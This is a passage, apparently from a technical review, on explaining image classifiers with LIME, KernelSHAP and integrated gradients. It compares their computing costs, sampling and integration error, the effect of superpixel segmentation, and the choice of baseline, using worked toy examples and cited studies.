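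Agreement between attribution methods is not enough to show that they have found what the model relies on. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so methods may agree just because they share axioms. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and two simpler methods with direct interventions on the internal features of a language model. How closely the methods agreed with one another did not correspond to how closely they matched the measured effects, and most of the apparent links between attributions and effects disappeared after statistical correction. The attributions detected inserted sentiment well above chance but failed to locate deletions. The experiment involved no images, so it is only indirect evidence about pixel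 maps.

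## What each method costs to compute

Measuring the effect of hiding one region takes two runs of the classifier. An attribution map takes from about a hundred runs to many thousands, and these usually account for most of the computing time. Counting forward and backward passes therefore allows a comparison of the methods that doesn't depend on hardware.

### Counting passes

LIME needs one forward pass for each altered image. Ribeiro and colleagues note that its running time depends on the number of samples and the time per pass, not on the size of the training set. LIME also segments the image once and fits one regression. With 1,000 samples and 60 superpixels, fitting the regression to a 1,000-by-60 table takes far less time than running a deep network 1,000 times.

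KernelSHAP needs one forward pass per coalition if a single image, such as uniform grey, fills the hidden regions. Some users draw the fill from a set of background images instead. KernelSHAP then combines every coalition with every background image and averages the scores, so the number of passes is the number of coalitions times the number of backgrounds. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses 100 background samples for KernelSHAP on tabular data. With 100 background images and 1,024 coalitions, one photograph would take 102,400 passes.

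Computing exact Shapley values for M regions requires running the classifier on all 2ᴹ coalitions, which is 16 for the toy classifier, 65,536 for 16 regions and about 10¹⁵ for 50. At 10,000 images per second, 50 regions would take more than 3,500 years.

Integrated gradients needs one forward and one backward pass per step. The number of pixels doesn't affect the number of steps, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. A backward pass takes roughly as long as one or two forward passes, so 50 steps take as long as 100 to 150 forward passes. LIME with its default 1,000 samples therefore takes about 7 to 10 times as long.

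| Method and setting | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100–150 |
| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | 600–900 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,024 coalitions, one fill | 1,024 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps on each of 50 noisy copies | 5,000–7,500 |
| Exact Shapley values, 16 regions | 65,536 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,024 coalitions, 100 backgrounds | 102,400 |

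The difference shrinks when a user wants maps for several classes. Each forward pass returns the scores of all classes, so LIME and KernelSHAP only repeat the regression for each class. Integrated gradients needs a separate backward pass for each class at each step. For ten classes, 50 steps take 50 forward and 500 backward passes, equivalent to 550 to 1,050 forward passes, while LIME still needs 1,000.

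### Sampling error in LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP sample their altered images at random, so two runs on the same photograph give different attributions. Fixing the random seed makes the runs agree, but a different seed would still give different attributions.

The size of this error is easy to work out for LIME when all samples count equally. A region's slope is then roughly the difference between two average scores. Each average uses about N/2 of the N images, so the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about

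2r / √N,

where r is the typical error of the weighted sum on the altered images. For the toy classifier, r is 0.15. With 1,000 samples, each slope has a standard error of about 0.01, and with 150, the default in DEEL's implementation, about 0.024. Region b's slope is 0.15, so 1,000 samples are plenty here. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

If the classifier is itself a weighted sum of regions, r in the formula is zero, and any sufficiently large sample gives the same slopes. LIME's attributions vary most for classifiers that a weighted sum describes badly. This fits a result by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for nonlinear ones.

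LIME's default of 1,000 samples is far too few for some classifiers, such as the detector that needs ten superpixels at once. Only about one random image in 1,024 shows all ten, so 1,000 samples may include one such image, several or none. Each superpixel's LIME weight is about 0.002, and the standard error is about as large. Reducing the error to a tenth of the weight would take about 100,000 samples.

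Users can check whether LIME's sample is large enough by running it several times with different seeds. Zhang and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of several cases and counted how often each feature ranked among the top few. For one newsgroup message, the top three words were the same every time. For some other cases, including points from their synthetic data, the top features varied between runs. For images, they cite Lee and colleagues, who found that LIME coloured the superpixels differently from run to run. Even when runs agree, LIME may not have found the features that matter locally.

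Repeated runs are also a good check for KernelSHAP, because its attributions have the correct total however few coalitions it draws, so the total can't show whether it drew enough. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) introduce a version of SHAP that scores shapes extracted from the image, and test it with 32 to 4,096 coalitions. Its average deletion and insertion scores, which measure how the class score changes as regions are removed or restored in order of attribution, stay the same to three decimals from 256 coalitions onwards. But these scores depend only on the order of the regions and are averaged over 200 images, so the attributions for a single image could still vary.

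Better sampling can reduce the error without extra passes. A user can estimate Shapley values by revealing the regions in random orders and averaging what each region adds. In the toy classifier, region b adds 0.60 if it comes after both a and c, which happens in a third of orders, and nothing otherwise. If the photograph had 50 regions, with the other 46 as irrelevant as d, each order would take 49 new passes, so about 1,000 passes would cover 20 orders. The standard error of the estimate for b would be 0.063, nearly a third of its Shapley value of 0.20.

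Pairing each order with its reverse makes the estimate more precise. Region b cannot come after a and c in both orders, so a pair's average is 0.30 in two thirds of cases and zero in the rest. This average varies less than that of two unrelated orders. Ten pairs take the same number of passes as 20 separate orders and reduce the standard error to 0.045. The equivalent for KernelSHAP is to draw each coalition with its complement, which shows exactly the regions the coalition hides.

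### KernelSHAP on single pixels

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel is its own region, KernelSHAP's regression has 50,176 unknowns, so it needs at least about that many coalitions for a unique solution and many more for a good estimate.

Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain each 784-pixel MNIST digit, or about 64 samples per pixel. At the same ratio, an image with about 50,000 pixels would need 3.2 million forward passes, which would take more than five minutes at 10,000 images per second. Recording which pixels are shown or hidden in each sample would take about 160 gigabytes at one byte per entry, and the matrix for solving the regression directly would take another 20 gigabytes.

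The result would probably still be mostly noise. If 50,176 pixels share a score difference of 0.80, the average attribution is 0.000016. LIME's formula is only a rough guide for KernelSHAP, but with r = 0.15 and 3.2 million samples it gives a standard error of about 0.00017, ten times the average attribution. Grouping pixels into superpixels leaves fewer unknowns and larger attributions, which is why KernelSHAP on photographs normally scores superpixels.

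### Integration error in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has no random error if the baseline is fixed, so repeated runs give the same map. Its error comes from using a finite number of steps. The usual check is whether the attributions satisfy completeness, which takes at most two extra forward passes, one for the photograph and one for the baseline.

The choice of points along the path can matter more than their number. The standard sum uses the gradient at the end of each step. The toy classifier's gradients grow along the path, so this makes the total too high by about 1.2/m for m steps. Using the gradient at the middle of each step makes the total too low by only about 0.3/m².

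| Steps | Total, end of each step | Total, middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.064 | 0.788 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.799 |
| 50 | 0.824 | 0.800 |
| exact | 0.800 | 0.800 |

For the toy formula, integrated gradients is more accurate with five steps sampled at midpoints than with 50 steps sampled without them, because the formula's gradients change smoothly. In networks with ReLU units, gradients can jump between nearly identical images, so the benefit may be much smaller.

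The attributions can add up to the correct total even if some of them haven't converged, because a value that is too high for one pixel can cancel one that is too low for another. A more thorough check is to double the number of steps and compare the two maps pixel by pixel.

### Measured times

Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network, but they didn't state the hardware or the number of samples. They also reported that LIME with 5,000 samples explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. If they used 5,000 samples for Inception too, each forward pass took about 0.12 seconds.

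Sampling methods are now much faster, and in some comparisons faster than integrated gradients. Prabhakaran and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They ran KernelSHAP on 50 superpixels with 1,024 coalitions and a grey fill. Their comparison includes Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer's activations and gradients in one forward and backward pass.

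| Seconds per image | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 3.05 | 1.08 | 1.64 |

Integrated gradients took twice as long as KernelSHAP, although with 50 steps it should take about a seventh to a tenth of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report the number of steps or the hardware, so the cause is unclear. They may have used an unusually large number of steps. If forward passes ran at the same speed as in KernelSHAP, integrated gradients would have needed roughly 500 to 1,200 steps to take as long as it did.

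Batching seems a likelier explanation. Graphics processors are much faster when they process images in large batches. KernelSHAP's 1,024 passes on ResNet-50 took 0.4 milliseconds each, which suggests it used them. Grad-CAM processed one image in 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, so 50 to 100 such runs, an ordinary number of steps for integrated gradients, would take 0.5 to 2 seconds in sequence. Integrated gradients took about that long on two of the three networks. If its steps did run one at a time, the reversed ranking is due to the software rather than the method.

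Software can also process integrated gradients in batches, because the images along a straight path don't depend on one another. Memory limits the batch size. During a forward pass alone, the software can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but a backward pass needs those outputs again. Integrated gradients therefore uses more memory per image than a method that runs only forward passes, so fewer images fit in a batch. Guided integrated gradients is harder to speed up, because it has to compute the gradients at one step before it can choose the next image.

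Other measurements also suggest that computing time depends heavily on the set-up. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.251 seconds for integrated gradients on a ViT-B/16 with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, about a twelfth of the 3.05 seconds in the table for the same architecture. Published times are therefore hard to compare unless the papers also report the number of passes, the batch size and the hardware.

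### Learned explainers

A learned explainer is a second network trained to produce attribution maps for one particular classifier. Most of the computation happens during training, and each new map then takes a single forward pass through the explainer. FastSHAP (2022), for example, trains such a network to estimate Shapley values.

Their own method trains the explainer directly on deletion and insertion instead of training it to imitate LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. The class score should fall quickly when the highest-ranked regions are removed and rise quickly when they are restored. Ordinary sorting has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in two attributions either leaves their order unchanged or swaps it abruptly, so the method uses a smooth approximation of sorting during training. To save time, it ranks grid cells instead of individual pixels and tests only 16 points along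 each curve.

Training an explainer for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four NVIDIA RTX 6000 graphics cards, and each map then took 0.016 seconds. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that the explainer makes up for its training time after about 19,000 maps when compared with a method that takes 0.86 seconds per map. By the same calculation, it would need about 69,000 maps when compared with integrated gradients, which takes 0.251 seconds per map. Both figures count an hour on four cards as one hour. Counting each card's time separately makes them four times as large, or about 276,000 maps for integrated gradients.

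An explainer trained for one classifier must be replaced, or at least adjusted, to explain another. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier for one pass through the data with a small white circle added to every training photograph of sunglasses, and it learned to use the circle. The explainer trained for the original classifier still highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Its maps shifted to the circle only after the researchers adjusted it on each image, over up to five steps, using gradients from the retrained classifier.

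On the ordinary ViT-B/16, even three such steps bring the time per map to 0.547 seconds, about twice that of integrated gradients. The fast maps therefore did not reflect the kind of change an auditor would want to find, and correcting them removed their speed advantage. Training also requires a representative set of images, which may not be available for a proprietary model.

### Explaining fewer images

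Users can also save time by not explaining every image. Mikriukov and colleagues propose estimating first how uncertain the classifier is, and skipping the images with the highest uncertainty, where they expect explanations to be unstable. For neural networks, they run the classifier 50 times with random units switched off and measure how much its output varies. If this takes m passes, an explanation takes d passes and the user skips a fraction ν of the images, the cost relative to explaining everything is

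q = m/d + (1 − ν).

If estimating the uncertainty takes 50 forward passes per image and LIME takes 5,000, skipping LIME on half the images cuts the total computation to 51% of what running it on every image would take (q = 0.51). Integrated gradients takes only 100 to 150 forward-pass equivalents at 50 steps, so skipping half the images gives a q between 0.83 and 1.00 and may save nothing.

The evidence that the skipped explanations are the unstable ones comes mostly from tabular data. Mikriukov and colleagues measured how well LIME's ranking of features survived small changes to the input, on a scale where 1 means an unchanged ranking. Skipping half the cases raised the average from 0.64 to 0.69 on a dataset of beans and from 0.75 to 0.81 on rice, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.73 on wine. They also added increasing noise to 100 photographs of tomato leaves. Average uncertainty rose at each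 noise level, while the average stability of the integrated gradients maps fell. These are averages over all the photographs, so they don't establish that uncertainty identifies which images have unstable maps.

### The cheapest method for a given task

When a network's gradients are available, integrated gradients usually needs the least computation of the three methods to produce one map. It needs less computation than LIME with 1,000 samples until it reaches about 330 to 500 steps. Averaging over many noisy copies of the image or many baselines quickly removes this advantage.

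Many users don't have access to gradients. An online service may return only class scores, and some models have no useful gradients. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A user could in principle estimate a network's gradients from its scores by changing one input number at a time, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 150,000 forward passes for each step of integrated gradients, or 7.5 million for 50 steps.

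LIME and KernelSHAP need only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME so that the classifier can return a yes or no for each class instead of a probability. With the same number of samples and a single fill for hidden regions, the two methods need about the same amount of computation, so computation is no reason to prefer one over the other.

If the image is divided into ten regions or fewer, computing exact Shapley values takes at most 1,024 passes, only slightly more than LIME's default, and leaves no sampling error.

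## How superpixels and pixels change the map

Dividing a photograph into ten regions makes exact Shapley values practical to compute, but the map can then contain only ten scores, one per region. LIME and KernelSHAP normally score superpixels that an algorithm draws before the classifier runs, while integrated gradients scores every pixel. Some of the difference between their maps comes from this choice of unit rather than from how the methods divide credit.

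### The case for each unit

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* that nobody can tell from a single pixel what it depicts or where in the image it belongs. Hiding one pixel also tells us little about a classifier. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) argue in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the information in an image generally lies in the relationships between many pixels, so altering one is unlikely to change the prediction much.

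Gradient methods don't need to hide pixels one by one, but their attributions can still be unreliable. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with artificial two-pixel images. The score is 1 when both pixels have a brightness of 127, and takes random values of at most 0.5 at the other points of a grid. Both pixels matter equally near the peak, yet for some of these functions integrated gradients gives one of them zero, because the attribution depends on how the score changes along the whole path from the baseline. Completeness only requires the two attributions to sum to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. That difference is at least 0.5 here, so a region containing both pixels would always get a substantial attribution, however arbitrary the split between them.

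The main argument for scoring individual pixels is that no segmentation limits in advance what the map can show. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis (2022)*, which used a region method to explain predictions about app screens, warns that regions may leave out important details. Sundararajan and colleagues could tell that their retina network focused on the edges of lesions only because each pixel had its own score, whereas a superpixel covering a whole lesion would have hidden the pattern.

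### How quickshift and SLIC form superpixels

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation method, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It estimates how densely other points surround each one and links every point to the nearest point of higher density. It then cuts the links that exceed a chosen length, and each group of pixels that remains linked becomes a superpixel. Allowing longer links or estimating density over a wider area gives fewer, larger superpixels. Another setting balances colour against position. The number of superpixels varies from image to image because no setting fixes it.

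SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) lets the user request a number k. For an image of N pixels, it places k centres on a grid with spacing S = √(N/k). It assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats these two steps until the centres settle. The distance is

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is a setting called compactness. A high m produces nearly square superpixels, while a low m lets them follow colour edges into irregular shapes. For a pixel half a grid spacing from a centre, position counts as much as a colour difference of 5 when m is 10, and of 20 when m is 40.

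Neither segmentation algorithm uses the classifier, so a change to the image can alter the regions, and with them the map, without changing the class score. *LIMEcraft (2021)* reports that noise has this effect on LIME, and that superpixels also work badly when one object partly covers another.

### How a small cue disappears

With k = 50, SLIC divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into about 50 superpixels of roughly 1,000 pixels each. Suppose a medical classifier adds 0.40 to its score when an entire 10 by 10 pixel marker is visible. The marker's attribution then depends on where the superpixel boundaries fall.

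| Segmentation | LIME, very wide kernel | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| the marker is its own superpixel | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| the marker shares a superpixel with 900 irrelevant pixels | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| the marker crosses three superpixels | 0.10 each | 0.13 each |
| the marker shares a superpixel with background that lowers the score by 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

When the marker shares its superpixel with irrelevant pixels, the superpixel's score is correct, but the map gives all 1,000 pixels the same colour. A reader would see a highlighted patch of chest containing the marker and might conclude that the classifier relied on the chest. When the background pixels in the superpixel count against the class, their effect cancels the marker's and the patch looks unimportant.

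Thin objects are especially affected because they cross many superpixel boundaries. If a tube crossed ten superpixels and affected the classifier's score only when all ten were visible, SHAP would give each superpixel 0.04 and LIME would give each about 0.0008.

### Studies that vary the segmentation

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found such a case in practice. They studied a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many documents in the dataset carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies showed that obscuring the codes makes classifiers less accurate. Telnoff and colleagues compared LIME on SLIC superpixels with LIME on boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around each piece of text.

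LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. An auditor using SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut in those ten. The comparison favours text boxes because it covers only documents where LIME with text boxes ranked the code first.

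Telnoff and colleagues think the surrounding background dilutes the code's score, but irrelevant background wouldn't reduce a superpixel's LIME weight, as the marker example shows. Instead, the code may have been split between superpixels, background that counted against the class may have cancelled its effect, or sampling error may have hidden that effect.

They also ran LIME repeatedly on each document and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time.

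| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| text boxes and a 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Much of the improvement in stability probably comes from having fewer regions to estimate, although Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to regions that match the document's structure. The plain 4 by 4 grid ignores the text, but its attributions agree best between runs, and agreement falls as the grid around the text boxes gets finer.

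Schallner and colleagues studied a network that detects malaria parasites in blood cells. For 85 infected cells, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant. The average overlap was 0.52 with default quickshift, 0.89 with tuned quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, an algorithm that grows regions outward from seed points. The classifier was the same throughout, so changing the segmentation was enough to change the highlighted area. The ranking of the algorithms is less informative, because the researchers tuned the settings to maximise this overlap, and overlap with a person's marking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

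Pihlgren and Främling separated the effect of segmentation from that of the attribution formula by testing more than 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They gradually covered each image twice, starting once with the lowest-ranked pixels and once with the highest, and measured the gap between the average class scores. Replacing a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels raised this gap from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points for LIME and from 14.6 to 17.5 for SHAP. Switching between the two formulas on the same regions changed the gap by at most 0.4 points. The method of choosing which regions to hide had a larger effect than either. With the largest samples, LIME's gap was 25.8 points when each region had an even chance of being hidden and 18.2 when the software started with images that hid very few or nearly all regions. Papers that compare LIME with SHAP while also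 changing these settings may therefore credit the formula with a difference that the settings caused.

### LIME and integrated gradients on the same regions

Garreau and Mardaoui give a way to check how much LIME and integrated gradients differ when both score the same superpixels. They first prove that LIME's weights settle around fixed values as the number of altered images grows. With a very wide kernel, these values are differences in average score, like the toy classifier's slopes.

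The number of samples the theorem proves sufficient grows with d⁷ × exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. For 60 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, this factor is about 10⁴⁰. LIME's output may stabilize with far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't show that 1,000 are enough.

The connection to integrated gradients comes from approximating the classifier by a weighted sum between the replacement image and the photograph, since LIME is exact for weighted sums. Garreau and Mardaoui use the average gradient along the straight path as each pixel's weight. The result is

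LIME score of a superpixel ≈ sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

This requires integrated gradients to use LIME's replacement image as its baseline, so a black baseline would not match LIME's default, which uses mean colours. It also requires a classifier whose score changes smoothly. A random forest's score does not, so integrated gradients gives every superpixel zero, even if LIME does not.

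The two methods agree less as networks get deeper. On small images, the overlap between their top five superpixels fell from 0.99 for one hidden layer to 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71 for networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers. The lower overlap on large networks means that between two and three of the five superpixels are shared. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the scores differ considerably, although the superpixels the methods disagree on tend to be close together.

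For simple networks, the choice of unit explains nearly all of the difference in which regions the methods pick. For large networks, about half of the top five still differ when both methods use the same regions and replacement. The remaining difference must have other causes, such as LIME's sampling error and the difference between hiding regions and fading in the whole image, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

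Merging regions can also change the scores of regions outside the merger. If a segmentation algorithm joins b and c of the toy classifier into one superpixel, the attributions become:

| | a, with b and c separate | b and c added up | a, with b and c merged | merged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

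LIME and SHAP now give more credit to region a, because it shares the joint effect with one partner instead of two. The integrated gradients result doesn't change, because the method scores the pixels first and adds them up afterwards. The three methods agree exactly after merging, but this is a coincidence. Without the square in the formula, integrated gradients would give each region 0.40, while LIME and SHAP would still give 0.50 to region a and 0.30 to the merged region.

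### Methods in between

XRAI uses the pixel scores from integrated gradients to rank regions of the image. It segments the image six times at different scales, so the regions overlap and the result doesn't depend on a single segmentation. It computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline. Starting with an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the region with the highest attribution per unit of area until the mask covers the image or no regions are left.

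In an explanation of the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Kapishnikov and colleagues found positive and negative pixels on both animals, but the total was positive for the cat and negative for the dog. Summing attributions over a region can therefore remove misleading noise. It can also remove real evidence, because the retina lesions with positive edges and negative centres could sum to almost zero. XRAI discards regions smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels, which blurs thin cues.

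ShapBPT lets the classifier influence where the map becomes detailed. Rashid and colleagues object that LIME cannot refine a poor segmentation once it has started. Their method begins with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter,

where the first term adds up the squared ranges of the three colour channels. This continues until one region covers the image, and the record of mergers forms a tree. ShapBPT then works down from the top, each time splitting the region with the largest total attribution, until it reaches a limit on runs of the classifier. Important areas end up with small regions and the rest stay coarse.

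The tree still affects the scores. Suppose it first merges b with c and a with d because their colours are similar. The Owen values are then 0.50 for a, 0.15 for b, 0.15 for c and 0 for d. The tree that paired a with b gave 0.35 for a, 0.15 for b, 0.30 for c and 0 for d. The classifier's formula is the same in both cases, but the photograph's colours have changed how the method divides credit. ShapBPT may also never split a region whose positive and negative parts cancel, because the region's total may stay too small.

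LIME can also score regions that follow object outlines. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, get these regions from Segment Anything, a network trained to outline objects. A user can score a car as a whole, then score its doors and windscreen separately. In their study they dropped regions under 500 pixels and gave the leftover area to the nearest region, so the 10 by 10 marker could not have had its own score.

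MorphoSHAP scores shapes that are either separate or nested. To find them, Prabhakaran and colleagues threshold the image at each brightness level, take the connected areas above or below that level, and fill their holes. KernelSHAP then estimates each shape's contribution. Labels such as "large, elongated" describe each shape's size and form, so users can compare explanations across images.

Nesting changes what a score means, because a pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is shown. For example, a classifier might output 1 when a pupil is visible and 0 otherwise, and the two shapes might be the pupil and the whole eye, including the pupil. Showing either shape reveals the pupil, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The map adds the values of all shapes containing each pixel, so the pupil gets 1 and the rest of the eye gets 0.5, even though the rest of the eye has no effect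 on the output. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well for classifiers that rely on fine texture.

### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer already divides the image into patches. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers before later layers combine them. Hiding a whole patch changes only one of these lists at the input. A superpixel's border usually cuts through many patches, so hiding the superpixel gives the network patches that mix real content with fill.

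Patches therefore suit questions about how a transformer handles its inputs. They are less suited to showing what in the photograph mattered, because the grid doesn't follow object boundaries. A patch can contain part of an ear and some of the sky, with a single score for both.

### Matching the unit to the question

No unit is best for every purpose, but a specific question determines how large the relevant evidence is and therefore which regions to use. To find out whether a wolf classifier relies on the background, a user can outline the animal and treat the rest of the image as a second region. Four runs of the classifier then give exact Shapley values, and the same runs show directly what hiding either region does. For the document network, the code needs its own region. To test whether a retina network uses a lesion's edge or its centre, the regions must be narrower than the lesion.

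*LIMEcraft* lets users draw regions by hand for this reason. Users who don't yet know what to look for can't do that and have to try several region sizes. If a patch stands out at one size and disappears at another, they then have something specific to test.

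## What counts as a missing pixel

Once the regions are chosen, somebody still has to decide what replaces the hidden pixels. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all depend on this choice because they compare the photograph with a version that has information removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts more than 20 explanation methods by how they remove features. LIME fills hidden image regions with default values, and KernelSHAP takes replacements from other cases in the data. Other methods use zeros, a blur or the output of a generative model.

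### Evidence that matches the baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient along the path by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls this difference the delta. If the delta is zero, the attribution is zero, however large the gradients are. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always get zero attribution, even if the classifier depends on them.

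Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, use an Inception network and a photograph of a killer whale to show that integrated gradients gives no importance to pixels that match the baseline's colour. A black baseline, for example, leaves the whale's black parts unmarked. They compare this with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0, a baseline of zeros would give it no importance, although that level would be fatal.

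LIME and SHAP have the same problem, because painting a black region black changes nothing. Suppose region a of the toy classifier is black and the fill is also black. Region a then keeps the value 1 when hidden, the baseline scores 0.30, and all three methods give attributions of 0, 0.30, 0.30 and 0. Yet a fill that removed a's evidence would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.10. The LIME package fills a patch with its mean colour by default, which likewise changes nothing if the patch is one flat colour.

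### The four-region example with a different baseline

A fill can also remove only part of the evidence. Suppose it leaves region a at half strength, so that a's baseline value is 0.5 while those of b, c and d are 0. The baseline then scores 0.20, which leaves 0.70 to divide among the regions.

| Method | Baseline value of a | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.65 |
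| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.5875 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under integrated gradients, region a's average gradient barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.55, but its difference from the baseline falls from 1 to 0.5, so its attribution is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. Regions b and c gain attribution because a is stronger at every point along the path, which makes the score more sensitive to b and c. Under SHAP, revealing a adds 0.55 in the third of orders where b and c are already visible and 0.10 in the rest, for an average of 0.25.

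Region a's lead over b shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.06 under integrated gradients and from 0.20 to 0.025 under SHAP, although the classifier and the photograph are the same. Both methods satisfy completeness with either baseline, so checking the sum of the attributions doesn't help a user choose between them.

### When zero is not black

A baseline of zeros can represent black or white, depending on how the pixel values are scaled. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network with the same weights for the same digits, but with pixel values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks make the same prediction for every digit, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced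 different maps for them. The maps were identical when the baseline was the darkest value in each network's data.

In the two-by-two "cat" classifier, subtracting 1 from every pixel turns 1, 0, 0.5 and 0 into 0, −1, −0.5 and −1. Raising the bias from 0.5 to 3.5 keeps the cat score at 2, but a baseline of zeros is now a white image instead of a black one.

| Pixel values | What zero stands for | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
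|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | black | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | white | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The second pixel's attribution goes from zero to the largest. This matters in practice because many image networks first subtract the training set's average colour from each photograph, so a baseline of zeros is that average colour.

Kindermans and colleagues also added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit, again with adjusted biases. This time neither baseline helped, and the maps explaining a digit showed a cat. Adding the same drawing to the baseline would have restored the original maps, because the drawing would have cancelled out when the baseline was subtracted from the input. The experiment is therefore a good argument against choosing a baseline by its numerical value without looking at it as an image, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients with a baseline chosen as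 an image. Kindermans and colleagues accept that undoing the shift beforehand would solve the problem in their examples, but they want a general rule for choosing baselines and don't have one.

### Mean colour, blur and noise

Black can stand for a missing pixel because a network's prediction for a black image is often close to neutral. The mean colour of the training set is a more typical value, and few pixels differ from it as much as white differs from black. But the mean may not resemble any real input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns about mean states that never occur in the data, and *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) found, for tumour-slide classifiers, that the dataset mean often favours the dominant class.

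A baseline of any single colour hides evidence of that colour, because pixels that match the baseline get no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore try a baseline that gives each pixel the valid value farthest from its own, so that every pixel differs from the baseline. They reject it as a way to represent missing pixels because the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the original photograph.

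A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people mean by missing information, because it removes detail but keeps the rough layout. However, blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so smooth areas get little credit compared with edges and fine texture. If a classifier recognises a bird by its plain yellow breast, the attribution map could highlight the bird's outline instead.

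A random-noise baseline does not favor texture in this way, but some of its pixels happen to fall close to the photograph's own values. Those pixels receive almost no attribution, regardless of how the classifier uses them. Averaging the maps from many noise images largely removes these gaps.

### Expected gradients

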